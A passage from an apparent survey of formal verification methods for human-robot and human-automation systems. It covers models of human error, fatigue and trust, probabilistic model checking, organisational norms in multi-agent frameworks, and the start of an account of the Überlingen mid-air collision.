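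Fatigue, trust and attention are harder to add to a model because they change gradually and nobody can observe them directly. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) reviews how human-factors researchers describe them. Research on vigilance began in the Second World War, when sonar operators missed weak signals from submarines towards the end of their watch. People also become complacent, missing more of a machine's failures when the machine is more reliable. Experiments found that trust comes in degrees and that a temporary fault can erode it even if the fault does no lasting damage. By default, a Brahms agent trusts other agents completely, however often they have been wrong. Modellers who want to improve on this have no agreed formula to use. Mental workload has no accepted definition, and some critics dismiss workload, trust and complacency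 as "folk" concepts, although defenders point to a large body of experiments.

Most of the BDI checks described so far also treat reasoning as instantaneous, but people take longer to decide when they have more options, and they respond poorly to a signal that closely follows another. If an operator needs two seconds to notice a problem and press stop, a robot moving at 65 cm a second travels another 1.3 metres. A model that records only the order of events leaves out that distance.

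### Too strict and too free

Suppose a technician has to clear a jam inside a robot's cell. The procedure has five steps: pause the robot, go in, clear the jam, come out and press resume. The robot moves whenever it isn't paused, and she can reach both the pause and resume buttons from inside. The safety requirement is that the robot never moves while she is in the cell.

A fixed script contains only the correct procedure, so the requirement holds. The script under-approximates the technician because it leaves out things she might do, such as going in without pausing the robot.

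The modeller could instead let the technician take any of the five actions at any time. The script is then one of 5⁵ = 3,125 possible sequences of five actions. A model checker finds the runs in which she forgets to press pause. It also finds runs in which she presses pause and resume forever and never goes in, which violate the requirement that she eventually clears the jam. This model over-approximates her behaviour because it includes much that no technician would do, so an engineer has to separate real faults from false alarms by hand.

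Over-approximating human behaviour is the safer mistake when the requirement is that something never happens. If the designer adds a sensor that stops the robot whenever somebody is in the cell, the safety requirement holds in all 3,125 sequences and in every longer one, and the engineer needs no theory of human error. Engineers need more detailed models of people when no affordable design is safe if people can act freely, or when the requirement is that something gets done.

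### Error plans and false beliefs

The simplest way to put a mistake into a BDI agent is to give it a faulty plan alongside the correct one. Both plans have the same goal and conditions, but the faulty one omits the step of pausing the robot. The model checker tries both, as SPIN did with the cases where Bob remembered to flush the toilet and where he forgot.

A false belief can produce the same accident without any faulty plan:

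1. The technician pauses the robot and believes that it is paused.
2. A colleague at another control panel presses resume.
3. Nothing tells the technician, so her belief stays as it was.
4. Her plan for going in requires only that she believes the robot is paused, so she goes in.

Human-factors researchers call a mismatch between an operator's idea of a machine and its actual state mode confusion. According to Wang and Pinto, common causes include machines that change mode without a command from the user and machines that give too little feedback. In AJPF's notation, the designer can check for it with

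□ (B(technician, paused) → P(paused))

which fails at the second step, before anybody is in danger. The false belief also points to a different repair. A technician who forgets to pause the robot needs a reminder or an interlock, but one who followed the procedure needs a light that shows when the robot is live.

### A drone that calls for attention

A designer can also direct people's attention by making the machine report what they need to know. *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Archibald, Calder and colleagues, 2021) extends the BDI language CAN in two ways, using the example of a drone that retrieves objects for a human teammate. The drone's program records whether each task is pending, active, successful or failed, and estimates its progress. It also has rules that create a new task when the drone holds a certain belief. If the engine fails,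 the drone lands, comes to believe that it has parked, and adopts the task of sending its coordinates to the teammate.

The progress estimate counts steps. A drone that has reached the third of four steps reports 75%. If that step fails and the drone switches to a longer plan, the figure may drop to 40%. Since a step counts the same whether it takes a second or ten minutes, a teammate who plans her work around these figures could easily misjudge the time left.

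The model of the example has 44 states, and all the properties held. One of them was that if the drone believes it has parked, it eventually adopts the task of notifying the teammate. The property does not cover whether the message arrives. The human is only the recipient of the message and has no beliefs, workload, attention or possible responses in the model. The check therefore shows that the drone tries to direct somebody's attention. To find out whether it succeeds, the researchers would need a second agent for the teammate and a property such as

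□ (P(parked) → ◇ B(teammate, parked))

They would also have to decide when she might miss the message. Brahms offers one way to do this, because what a Brahms agent can notice depends on its current activity.

### Generating errors from a description of the task

A modeller who writes faulty plans by hand will include only the mistakes she thinks of. Task models are more systematic. They break a job down through a hierarchy of activities into single actions, and software can then generate departures from the correct sequence.

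The generator needs a list of the forms that errors take. *How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics* (Askarpour, 2020) reports Erik Hollnagel's list of "phenotypes", which include leaving an action out, repeating it, reversing the order of actions, acting too early or too late, and inserting an action from elsewhere in the task. A phenotype describes what an observer would see without specifying its cause.

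If the technician makes a single error, by omitting a step, repeating a step or swapping two neighbouring steps, her procedure has 5 + 5 + 4 = 14 faulty versions. In four of them she ends up in the cell with a moving robot, either because she enters before pausing it (two versions) or because she presses resume from inside (two versions). An engineer can read 14 cases far more easily than 3,125. Allowing a second error adds as many as 196 more, many of them duplicates, so the number of errors allowed in one run largely determines how much work the check takes.

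Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu applied this idea to the operation of a radiation therapy machine in *Generating phenotypical erroneous human behavior to evaluate human-automation interaction using model checking* (2012). One generated error exposed a potential problem, and they presented a design change that prevents it. In *Generating Erroneous Human Behavior from Strategic Knowledge in Task Models*, Bolton and Bass generated errors from misapplied strategic knowledge (roughly, knowing how to do something but doing it at the wrong point). *Modeling Operator Behavior in the Safety Analysis of Collaborative Robotic Applications* (2017) describes a similar extension for people who share a workspace with a robot. Adding operators' errors revealed hazards that the original analysis had missed.

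Askarpour notes that phenotypes added by hand to a formal model produce too many false alarms, and suggests assigning a probability to each phenotype. Bolton, Zheng and Kang developed a method for doing this in *A formal method for including the probability of erroneous human task behavior*.

### Probabilities and a farm robot

A probabilistic model checker such as PRISM can analyse a model in which only some events have probabilities. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, explain that a Markov decision process combines probabilities with free choices, and that the model checker can find the worst case over all those choices. A modeller with good figures for a sensor but none for a person could assign probabilities to the sensor's behaviour and treat the person's actions as free choices.

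*Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (Adam, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives probabilities to both. The robot drives along rows of strawberries at night with an ultraviolet lamp that controls mildew but can injure people's eyes. The paper examines what happens when somebody approaches while the robot is moving from one row to the next. It counts anyone within 3 metres, the red zone, as injured. The yellow zone extends from 3 to 7 metres, and the green zone lies beyond it.

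Separate state machines describe the person, the robot and the detector that looks for people. At each tick of a clock, the person may move one zone closer to the robot. The robot pauses if the detector reports somebody in the green or yellow zone. Adam and colleagues defined three kinds of person. The last column shows each kind's chance of walking straight into the red zone in three ticks, calculated by multiplying Adam and colleagues' figures.

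| Person | Enters green | Enters yellow | Enters red | Walks straight in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate: determined to reach the robot | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Less aware: does not know the risk but is cautious | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.245 |
| Aware | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.075 |

The detector also came in three versions. The best detected a person 99% of the time in either zone, the average one 70% of the time in the yellow zone and 40% in the green, and the third did not work. Software translated the state machines into PRISM's language and ran 229 queries. Without a working detector, the probability of injury was above 0.1, and with the average one it was above 0.01. Compared with no detector, the average version reduced the risk by a factor of about 10 and the best by about 100. Greater awareness alone also reduced the risk, but not to an acceptable level.

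Adam and colleagues give no data for the human probabilities, which they base on "awareness and previous training". They say that the figures already allow for the robot's warning lights and sounds. The model multiplies these probabilities, so small changes matter. If each of the aware person's probabilities were 0.1 higher, the chance of walking straight in would nearly double, from 0.075 to 0.144. The comparison between detectors is more trustworthy than the absolute risks, since the pattern was the same for deliberate and aware people. A designer choosing a detector needs that comparison, but a regulator would want evidence for the absolute risk.

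### Fatigue in a hospital corridor

Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, modelled a patient who follows a robot along a hospital corridor. They used hybrid automata, which switch between a few states, such as walking and resting, while equations describe how quantities change within each state. For a rested person who starts walking, fatigue after *t* seconds is

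F(t) = 1 − e^(−λt)

where 0 means fully rested and 1 means exhausted. During rest, fatigue falls in a similar way. The robot moves at up to 65 cm a second, and starts, stops and recharges at random. The patient walks whenever the robot moves and passes out when fatigue reaches 1.

The researchers used statistical model checking, which simulates many random runs and estimates an event's probability from the share of runs in which it occurs. The chance that the patient passes out while the robot is moving was negligible in the first five minutes and exceeded 90% after two hours. The experiment took about ten minutes on a small computer.

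The formula comes from earlier work on fatigue by Stephan Konz. Lestingi and colleagues set λ to 0.005 so that 15 minutes of continuous walking would exhaust the patient, but they report no measurements to support that choice. In their equations, fatigue from a new walk starts at its fastest rate and adds to whatever is left from the last one. A patient who sets off half exhausted therefore passes out after ln 2 / 0.005, or about 139 seconds, while one who sets off with no fatigue only approaches exhaustion. A different rule for leftover fatigue could change the results considerably.

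This patient has no beliefs and makes no decisions. A person getting tired would normally slow down, sit down or ask the robot to wait, so the 90% figure mainly describes a case where the robot never checks on the patient and the patient never complains. It is still sensible for the robot to stop when the patient falls behind or a wearable device detects strain, as Lestingi and colleagues propose.

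*Formal Modeling and Verification of Multi-Robot Interactive Scenarios in Service Settings* (Lestingi, Sbrolli and colleagues, 2022) later extended the group's approach to several robots and to people with different physical characteristics. *Specification, stochastic modeling and analysis of interactive service robotic applications* (Lestingi, Bersani and colleagues) also compared the model's results with those of a real mobile robot.

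### Cognitive architectures

Cognitive architectures are general programs that simulate how people perceive, remember and decide. ACT-R, one of the best known, has separate memories for facts and procedures, and a pattern matcher that looks for a procedure to suit the current task. In such a model, errors can arise from the simulated memory and perception, so the modeller doesn't have to insert them one by one. Wang and Pinto consider this an advantage over task models.

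Models built in ACT-R or SOAR, a similar architecture, are difficult to verify because neither architecture has formal semantics. Somebody must first translate the model into a language that a model checker accepts and remove enough detail to avoid state explosion. Askarpour found that existing translations either depended on one case study or made arbitrary simplifications. SOAR also allows only one operation at a time, although a person working beside a robot may walk and signal to it at once. Programmable User Models, which describe a user's goals and their mental and physical actions, are easier to formalise, and researchers have done so for domestic service robots. These models also need simplifying for each new case.

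### What each method offers

| Method | What a successful check establishes | Data about people | How it scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDI agent with error plans or false beliefs | The requirement holds for every error the modeller included | A procedure and a list of plausible errors | State explosion as agents, beliefs and errors increase |
| Task model with generated errors | The requirement holds for every error of the chosen forms, up to a set number | A description of the correct task | Cost rises steeply with the number of errors per run |
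| Probabilistic model checking | A calculated probability, or the worst case over free choices | A probability for every choice that the modeller does not leave free | State explosion, though regular models can be very large |
| Hybrid automata with statistical model checking | An estimated probability with a margin of error | Equations, rates and a probability for every choice | Depends mainly on the number and length of the simulations |
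| Cognitive architecture | The requirement holds for a simplified translation | A detailed account of memory, perception and the task | Poorly without heavy simplification |

PRISM and similar tools can handle large models if the structure is regular. Kwiatkowska and colleagues mention models of the Bluetooth protocol with more than 10¹⁰ states. Statistical model checking avoids storing the states. It needs at most about 385 independent runs to estimate a probability to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, whatever the size of the model. But to show with the same confidence that an accident happens less than once in a million runs, an engineer needs about three million runs without one.

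Running more simulations does not reduce uncertainty about people's habits. It only gives a more precise answer for the same guessed probabilities. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe "uncertain" Markov models, which can represent this lack of knowledge explicitly. With such a model, an engineer could specify that an aware person enters the red zone with a probability between 0.2 and 0.5, and calculate the worst result in that range.

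### The case for and against BDI

BDI models are easy to read. A nurse or technician can say whether a plan such as "if I believe the robot is paused, I go in" describes how she works, which would be hard to do with a transition matrix. A counterexample also includes the beliefs and plans behind each action, so an engineer can see why the modelled person did something dangerous. The farm model gives the probability that someone walks into the red zone but doesn't explain why they would.

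Recent research on AI assistants gives explicit models of people another use. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that an AI agent may produce a plausible account of a person's intentions without keeping a consistent model of them. They recommend combining language models with a structured record of the person's beliefs, goals and intentions, so that people can inspect inconsistencies. They acknowledge that explicit models have taken a lot of engineering to build. Language models could propose the contents, but somebody would still have to validate them.

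The main objection to BDI is that it is best at describing deliberate action, while many accidents begin with less deliberate behaviour. Standard BDI languages have no built-in way to represent tiredness, habit or a wandering mind. A modeller can imitate their effects with extra plans and random lapses, but the model then explains the causes no better than a list of error phenotypes does.

The explanations can also mislead, because the modeller supplies the person's reasons. The technician in a counterexample may go in because she believes the robot is paused, but a real technician might go in because she is in a hurry or because the robot has always stopped for her before. A brighter status light would not help her in either case. Wang and Pinto describe extracting an accurate mental model from an operator as an unsolved problem, so engineers need evidence from real operators before they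 base a repair on the beliefs in a counterexample.

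## Modelling organisations through roles and norms

A technician who pauses a robot before entering its cell is probably following a site procedure, and somebody else may have to approve her entry. Such rules belong to the organisation and stay in force when its staff change. A model of only individuals and their plans leaves out who may give an order, who must approve it and what happens when somebody ignores a rule.

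### Three ways to include an organisation

The simplest way to model an organisation is as a single agent, such as a control centre that sends clearances or a regulator that grants and withdraws permission. This adds few states to the model, but it gives the organisation only one set of beliefs. In reality, one department often doesn't know what another has just done, and an accident can depend on what a particular employee knew, as it did at the Zurich control centre before the Überlingen air collision of 2002.

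A modeller can instead describe roles, such as operator or supervisor, and attach duties that apply to whoever takes on each role. *A Framework for Normative MultiAgent Organisations* (Boissier and Hübner, 2009) gives the example of a laboratory where every agent with the role of student must write a thesis. Brahms groups are similar, since their members inherit workframes. But a Brahms agent simply carries out an inherited workframe, so the model has no separate record of a duty that the agent might neglect. Explicit duties also help when an organisation changes. *Verification and Analysis of Organisational Change* (McCallum, Vasconcelos and Norman, 2006) proposed tools for checking who holds which obligations, including delegated ones, under alternative structures.

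A separate layer of software can also monitor the agents, compare their actions with the organisation's rules and respond to violations. It does not need access to the agents' programs, so it suits an organisation that cannot inspect the people and robots who join it. The layer described in *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) can also change the rules while the system is running.

### What a norm contains

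A norm is a rule of an organisation stating what somebody must or must not do. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2013), in *Reasoning about Normative Update*, give it four parts:

(condition, obligation O(φ) or prohibition P(φ), deadline, sanction)

As an illustration, imagine a plant where a robot inspects a closed chamber. An operator looks after the robot, and a supervisor must authorise each entry. The rule about entry becomes

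(robot leaves, P(robot enters), supervisor authorises, robot suspended)

Once the robot leaves the chamber, it must not re-enter until the supervisor authorises it. If the robot re-enters without authorisation, the plant suspends it. The deadline is an event, the supervisor's authorisation, rather than a clock time.

A norm comes into force when its condition is true and stays in force, even if the condition stops being true, until somebody obeys or violates it. An agent violates an obligation if the deadline arrives before the agent has done its duty, and violates a prohibition if it does the forbidden thing before the deadline. For an obligation with condition *c* and deadline *d*, a violation occurs in any state where

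d ∧ ¬φ ∧ (c ∨ ((¬φ ∧ ¬d) S (c ∧ ¬φ ∧ ¬d)))

S means "since". The formula is true when the deadline has arrived, the duty is undone, and the condition either holds now or held at some earlier moment, with neither the duty nor the deadline occurring in between. The formula has to refer to earlier states because a single state may not reveal a violation. For example, a snapshot of the robot inside the chamber looks the same whether or not the supervisor authorised the entry.

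Because of this dependence on the past, a model checker has to track which norms are in force. A direct method may therefore need up to 2ⁿ copies of each state for n norms, or 1,024 for ten. Alechina and colleagues proved that checking a system under such norms is PSPACE-complete, even with one agent. The memory needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but all known methods can take exponential time in the worst case.

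### Preventing violations and punishing them

An organisation can make a violation impossible, which researchers call regimentation. For example, the plant could fit the chamber with a door that opens for the robot only after the supervisor's authorisation. In the model, regimentation removes every run that contains a violation.

Alternatively, the organisation can allow the violation and then respond to it. Boissier and Hübner divide this kind of enforcement into detecting that somebody has not followed a norm, evaluating whether that was a violation, and judging whether it deserves a sanction. Software can do the first step automatically, but the other two require reasoning. If the robot entered without authorisation because the operator had collapsed inside, somebody has to decide whether to suspend it, whereas a regimented door would have kept it out.

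A sanction in a model deters an agent only if the modeller makes that agent's choices depend on it, which is a further assumption about how people behave. A fine alone removes none of the actions that the model checker explores, so the property "the robot never enters without authorisation" can fail even in a model with severe sanctions.

Alechina and colleagues introduced a logic that counts sanctions instead. With E[≤0] standing for "there is a run with no sanctions", an engineer can check two things about the plant:

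- E[≤0] F inspected: it is possible to finish an inspection without breaking a rule.
- ¬E[≤0] F danger: nobody can reach a dangerous state without incurring a sanction.

The first fails if the rules are too strict for the work, and the second fails if they have a gap. Both depend on the logic's assumption that every violation is sanctioned, but a real supervisor may never learn of a violation.

Modelling the norms separately from the building and the machines is also practical, because norms change more often than either. An engineer can then check several sets of norms against the same physical model.

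### An illustration in which everybody obeys

Suppose the agents in the imaginary plant follow these rules.

| Agent | Rules |
|---|---|
| Operator | Ask for authorisation when an inspection is due. Go into the chamber only if the robot is outside and, as far as you know, has no authorisation. |
| Supervisor | When the operator asks, authorise the robot if you believe the chamber is empty. |
| Robot | Go in when the supervisor authorises it. Leave when the inspection is finished. |

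The organisation has these rules so that the robot and the operator are never in the chamber together:

□ ¬(P(robot inside) ∧ P(operator inside))

Here P is AJPF's operator for what is true in the environment, not a prohibition. The property fails, and a model checker could return this run:

1. An inspection is due, and the operator asks the supervisor for authorisation. The chamber is empty.
2. While she waits for an answer, she notices a loose hose on the chamber floor. The robot is outside and has no authorisation, so she goes in to fetch the hose.
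3. The supervisor still believes that the chamber is empty and authorises the robot.
4. The robot goes in while the operator is inside.

All three followed their own rules, and nobody violated the norm, because the authorisation came before the entry. A layer that watches for violations would report none. The regimented door would also have opened, since the authorisation was genuine. The danger arises because the supervisor's belief can go out of date and no rule requires the operator to tell him that she is going in. The rulebook therefore has a gap, since E[≤0] F (robot inside ∧ operator inside) is true in the logic with sanctions.

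Obliging the operator to tell the supervisor would narrow the gap but not close it, because her message could cross with his authorisation. A safer design has a single permit for the chamber. The supervisor gives it either to the robot or to the operator, and the holder returns it after leaving. The property then holds as long as everybody follows the rules. However, if the operator forgets to return the permit, the robot never inspects anything. The plant could add an obligation with a deadline:

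(operator leaves, O(permit returned), end of shift, warning)

This doesn't guarantee that she returns it, but it tells the supervisor when to start looking for it.

The result also depends on how the modeller represents the organisation. If a single "plant" agent had represented both the operator and the supervisor, it would have known that somebody was in the chamber, and the model would not have contained the dangerous run.

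### An organisation written as a program

Dennis, Tinnemeier and Meyer (2009), in *Model Checking Normative Agent Organisations*, put a norm-enforcing layer into AJPF together with the agents it regulates. This let them check both the organisation's records and the agents' beliefs, whereas earlier work on verifying organisations had mostly treated the agents as black boxes.

They wrote the organisation in a language they called ORWELL. It keeps two stores of facts, with names taken from the philosopher John Searle. Brute facts describe the state of the world, and institutional facts record the organisation's judgements about it. Three kinds of rule connect them:

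- effect rules specify how an agent's action changes the brute facts;
- counts-as rules specify which situations count as violations or as good behaviour;
- sanction rules turn those judgements into changes in the brute facts.

The example is a classic resource-sharing problem. Five agents sit round a table with one chopstick between each pair of neighbours, and each agent needs two chopsticks to eat. If they all pick up the chopstick on their right and wait for the other one, nobody ever eats. One solution is a protocol in which odd-numbered agents take the right chopstick first and even-numbered agents take the left one first.

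The organisation does not force the agents to follow the protocol. If agent 2 takes its right stick first, an effect rule records that it holds the stick, a counts-as rule records a violation, and a sanction rule takes away its food. An agent that has no food and has put both sticks down receives a new helping as a reward. These norms have no deadlines, because each rule depends only on the current situation.

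ORWELL's stores and rules resemble the beliefs and plans of a BDI agent, so Dennis and colleagues could build the organisation from AJPF's existing parts. In each cycle, the organisation receives an action, applies an effect rule, applies the counts-as rules until they produce nothing new, applies the sanction rules and sends the agent a result. A property such as B(org, punished(2)) is true if the organisation's store contains punished(2). The researchers did not prove that their version of ORWELL matches the language's original definition.

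They reduced the table to three agents to save time and built three systems. In system A, all the agents follow the protocol. In system B, all of them take the right stick first, which is wrong for agent 2. The agents in system C act almost at random, with at most five actions each. The three properties were:

- **No deadlock.** Whenever all the agents hold their right stick, or all hold their left, at least one of them believes it has eaten and is about to put its sticks down.
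- **Lasting punishment.** An agent that has been punished never has food again.
- **Punishment or reward.** An agent that violates the protocol either never has food again or eventually earns a reward.

| Property | A: follow the protocol | B: all take the right stick first | C: nearly random |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deadlock | True (40 min, 8,214 states) | False (2 min, 432 states) | False (16 s, 46 states) |
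| Lasting punishment | True (40 min, 8,214 states) | True (30 min, 5,622 states) | False (11 s, 57 states) |
| Punishment or reward | True (1 h 7 min, 9,878 states) | True (1 h 2 min, 10,352 states) | True (15 h, 256,049 states) |

AJPF found every failure within about two minutes, but confirming a property took at least half an hour. One check took 15 hours, even with only three agents, because it assumed almost nothing about them.

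Punishment is permanent in system B because its agents never put down a stick before they have eaten, so a punished agent can't earn the reward. A random agent can put its stick down and get its food back, so whether the sanction is permanent depends on the agents as well as the sanction rule.

The sanction can also harm agents that obeyed. In the agent program printed in the paper, an agent puts its sticks down only after eating. Once agent 2 has lost its food, it can never eat, so it keeps the stick that its neighbour needs. Checking the three properties would not reveal this, because none of them requires every agent to eat eventually.

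The formula for the last property also differs from its description. It treats holding only the left stick as a violation for every agent, although the protocol requires agent 2 to do this. A random agent 2 could take its left stick, keep its food and stop, which would make the printed formula false. Since AJPF reported the property as true, it probably checked a different formula.

The study's most useful result was the discovery of a bug in the organisation. The first version sent no answer to an agent that reached for a stick another agent was holding. In some runs, an agent that was trying to obey the rules then assumed it had the stick and reached for the other one, which violated the protocol. The bug was found only because the study included agents designed to obey. Random agents break the rules anyway, so one more violation would not have stood out.

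### Agents that reason about their own roles

In the 2009 study, only the organisation had a record of the norms. The agents followed the protocol, or didn't, because of how the researchers had programmed them. Jensen (2015), in *Model Checking AORTA*, used agents that can read the organisation's rules and decide what to do about them. AORTA is a component that a programmer adds to an existing agent, and it runs before the agent's own reasoning in each cycle:

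1. It checks which obligations have come into force, which the agent has met and which it has violated.
2. It lists the agent's options, such as taking on a role, working on something it is obliged to do, delegating a task or telling a colleague something useful.
3. It uses the agent's rules to act on at most one of those options.

In Jensen's library example, Bob takes on the role of borrower and borrows *1984*. The general rule that borrowers must return books becomes an obligation on Bob to return this book by a certain date. If he misses the deadline, AORTA records a violation. AORTA's vocabulary includes roles, objectives, dependencies between roles, obligations and violations, but not sanctions.

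Jensen added two operators to AJPF's property language. Org(ag, f) is true when *f* is among the agent's beliefs about the organisation, and Opt(ag, f) is true when *f* is one of its current options. The test case had two agents, Alice and Bob, who write a scientific paper together. The editor writes the title, abstract, section titles and conclusion, and the writer supplies the sections and references. One of the properties was

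□ (Org(alice, obliged to write the abstract) → ◇ B(alice, abstract written))

Other properties, all of which held, required Alice to find out that Bob was the writer, to tell him when the first draft was ready, and to eventually believe that the paper was finished. AJPF correctly rejected the claim that Alice eventually becomes a writer, after 11 states and 40 seconds.

The model had only 251 states, but AJPF needed about ten minutes to generate them. It then checked each of the simpler properties in about a tenth of a second or less, while a formula combining nearly all of them took 16 seconds.

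The agents in this test cannot fail at their work. Alice's plan for writing the abstract has one step, adding the belief that she has written it. Jensen kept the tasks simple to concentrate on coordination, and the results support the claim that these agents divide the roles and pass on the necessary messages. The results show little about what happens when an agent misses a deadline, and none of the 12 properties concerns a violation. The Technical University of Denmark's *AORTA* page mentions a harder case, in which a deceitful agent commits to an objective that it knows it can't achieve.

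AORTA's most valuable feature for teams of people and robots may be that each agent has its own beliefs about who holds which role. If an operator goes home and a colleague takes over, but nobody tells the robot, it may continue to take orders from the first operator. With Jensen's logical operators, an engineer could require that whenever the robot believes someone is the operator, the supervisor believes it too. ORWELL cannot represent such disagreements between agents, because its facts belong to the organisation as a whole.

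### Roles, groups and missions in Moise

Moise is a widely used platform for describing organisations of agents, and its concepts influenced AORTA's. A Moise description has three parts. The structural part defines roles and collects them into groups. The functional part breaks the organisation's goals into smaller ones and bundles these into missions. The normative part specifies which roles must or may commit to which missions. In an example from the Moise documentation, a football team consists of a defence group and an attack group, and one mission in a rehearsed play is to get into the opponents' goal area, shoot and score.

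A Moise description can also specify which roles an agent may hold at the same time. In the imaginary plant, such a rule could prevent the operator from acting as her own supervisor. Boissier and Hübner would regiment this kind of rule, so that any attempt to take on the second role fails. They leave other violations possible. Shared software tools detect these violations, and agents decide how to respond.

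Programmers often use Moise within JaCaMo, which combines it with the agent language Jason and a system for programming the agents' shared environment. *Coordenação de robôs ROS com Agentes BDI e MOISE* (Dias and de Brito, 2023) connects Jason agents to robots in ROS and uses Moise to coordinate them. The robots are simulated turtles that leave a coloured trail, and their task is to draw a square, a hexagon and a five-pointed star, in that order.

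The figures have 4, 6 and 10 sides. Dias and de Brito defined ten roles with one mission each. The agent in role 5, for example, had to draw the fifth side of the hexagon and of the star. Each agent had plans for drawing single sides but none for a whole figure, so the organisation alone determined the order of the figures and the division of labour. With fewer than ten robots, some held several roles. One robot needed 20 steps to draw all the figures, two needed 10 when the roles were well distributed, and ten needed 3.

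Dias and de Brito tested 28 ways of distributing the roles in simulation, without formal verification, and the robots drew all the figures correctly each time. But they tried only three of the 1,024 (2¹⁰) ways to divide ten roles between two robots. The simulations also included no people and gave the robots no reason to break a norm. A model checker could have covered every distribution, as well as runs in which one robot stops halfway through drawing a side.

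Some tools exist for checking JaCaMo systems. *RV4JaCa* (2022) describes monitors that check the agents while they are running, so they cover only the runs that happen.

### Norms, people and a real controller in one model

As of December 2026, no published study seems to formally verify a single model that combines explicit norms, a real robot's control program and agents that represent people. Several studies combine some of these elements.

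*Authoring and Verifying Human-Robot Interactions* (Porfirio, Sauppé and colleagues, 2018) presents a design tool called RoVer. A designer assembles an encounter from small building blocks, such as a greeting or a question, each of which includes the robot's behaviour and the person's possible responses. A model checker then tests the whole encounter against social norms written in temporal logic, for instance that the robot does not interrupt somebody who is speaking. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Authoring and verification of human-robot interactions* page, RoVer also turns the design into an executable program for the robot. In a trial with nine developers, the checks made them better at identifying violations. However, RoVer's norms are rules of etiquette, with no roles or sanctions, and the people it models respond to the robot but have no beliefs or goals of their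 own.

Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018), in *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, represented roles and norms explicitly and tested them on physical robots. In their test game, a catcher chases a runner, who has to visit letters on the floor and say a word beginning with each. Two robots played first. When a child took over as runner, the researchers only had to change the list of who held which role. They use "verification" to mean checking whether one given sequence of events follows the norms, rather than exploring everything the child or the robot might do.

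Rules can also conflict before anybody has broken one. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a care robot. One rule requires it to call the emergency services within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Another forbids it to call them for four minutes after a fall if the person on the floor doesn't agree. If the alarm sounds one minute after such a fall, the robot has to call by the third minute but may not call before the fourth. Software that uses a model checker can find such conflicts from the rules alone. These rules represent the person only through events and readings, such as "human on floor" and "human assents", so the check cannot show what a confused or mistaken person might do next.

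Other recent work leaves out the robot, the verification or the norms. *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams* (2025) proposes putting human developers and BDI agents under one set of obligations, permissions and prohibitions, but these teams write software and include no robots. Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad (2024) built *SONAR*, a BDI control system for robots that learn social norms from the people around them, using language models among other methods. They do not present it as formally verified. Lestingi, in *A Deployment Framework for Formally Verified Human Robot Interactions*, used a model of people and robots to estimate the likely outcome of a mission with statistical model checking and to generate code that runs through ROS. That model has no explicit norms.

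Computing time is probably one reason for the gap. AJPF took up to 15 hours to check three agents with chopsticks, and norms with deadlines would multiply the states again. Engineers can check the rulebook, the people and the controller separately, but in the imaginary plant all three would pass, because the dangerous run appears only in a model that includes the authorisation rule, the supervisor's outdated belief and the robot's decision to go in.

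## Air traffic control and the Überlingen collision

In 2013, NASA researchers published a Brahms model of the mid-air collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, and a systematic search of the model's possible runs. The model represents flight crews, controllers, a control centre and automated equipment. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) detects nearby aircraft and gives spoken instructions to the pilots, who do the flying. TCAS is not a robot, but the verification problem is the same as for a robot and its operators, because TCAS worked as designed and the failure lay in how people and machines interacted. *Some Challenges in the Design of Human-Automation Interaction for Safety-Critical Systems* (Feary and Roth, 2014) cites a count of 75 fatal accidents to commercial jets between 2003 and 2012, most of which also involved no major component failure.

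### Two instructions, seven seconds apart

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner was flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo jet from Bergamo to Brussels. Their routes crossed near Überlingen, and both were at 36,000 feet. The control centre in Zurich was responsible for them.

TCAS gives two kinds of warning. About 48 seconds before a predicted collision, a traffic advisory tells the pilots to look for the other aircraft. At about 35 seconds, a resolution advisory tells them to climb or descend. The last minute went as follows:

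1. Both crews received the traffic advisory.
2. The Zurich controller noticed the conflict and told the Tupolev to descend. Its crew began to do so.
3. About seven seconds after he began speaking, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed at once.
4. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS wanted them to climb. The captain replied that the controller was guiding them down, and they continued to descend.
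5. The Boeing's crew tried to report their descent, but the controller was using the radio frequency to talk to the Tupolev.

The controller did not know what instructions either crew had received from TCAS. His display still showed the Boeing at its old height because of the normal delay between radar sweeps.

Whether the Tupolev's crew broke a rule depends on which rules one consults. The usual account is that TCAS takes precedence over a controller, but a letter to the European air traffic agency Eurocontrol pointed out that the international procedures did not oblige pilots to obey TCAS, and that Russian regulations required them to put the controller first. Ten years later, according to Feary and Roth, crews might still follow a controller rather than TCAS, and were sometimes right to do so.

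Controllers routinely separate aircraft long before TCAS reacts. According to the German accident investigators, the Zurich controller should have acted at least a minute earlier than he did. Several things kept him from noticing the conflict:

- His colleague was resting in the lounge, as the company tolerated on quiet nights, so he was covering two workstations with different radio frequencies.
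- Engineers were working on the main radar system, which left him with a degraded display and without the visual alert that normally warns of a conflict.
- The same work had cut off the telephones, including the backup line. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger but could not reach Zurich.
- A delayed Airbus was about to land at Friedrichshafen, and he spent much of his time trying to phone the tower there.

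The maintenance memo did not mention that the visual alert would be switched off, and neither controller had read the memo. The controller handling the two aircraft may well have kept relying on the alert.

### The generalised model

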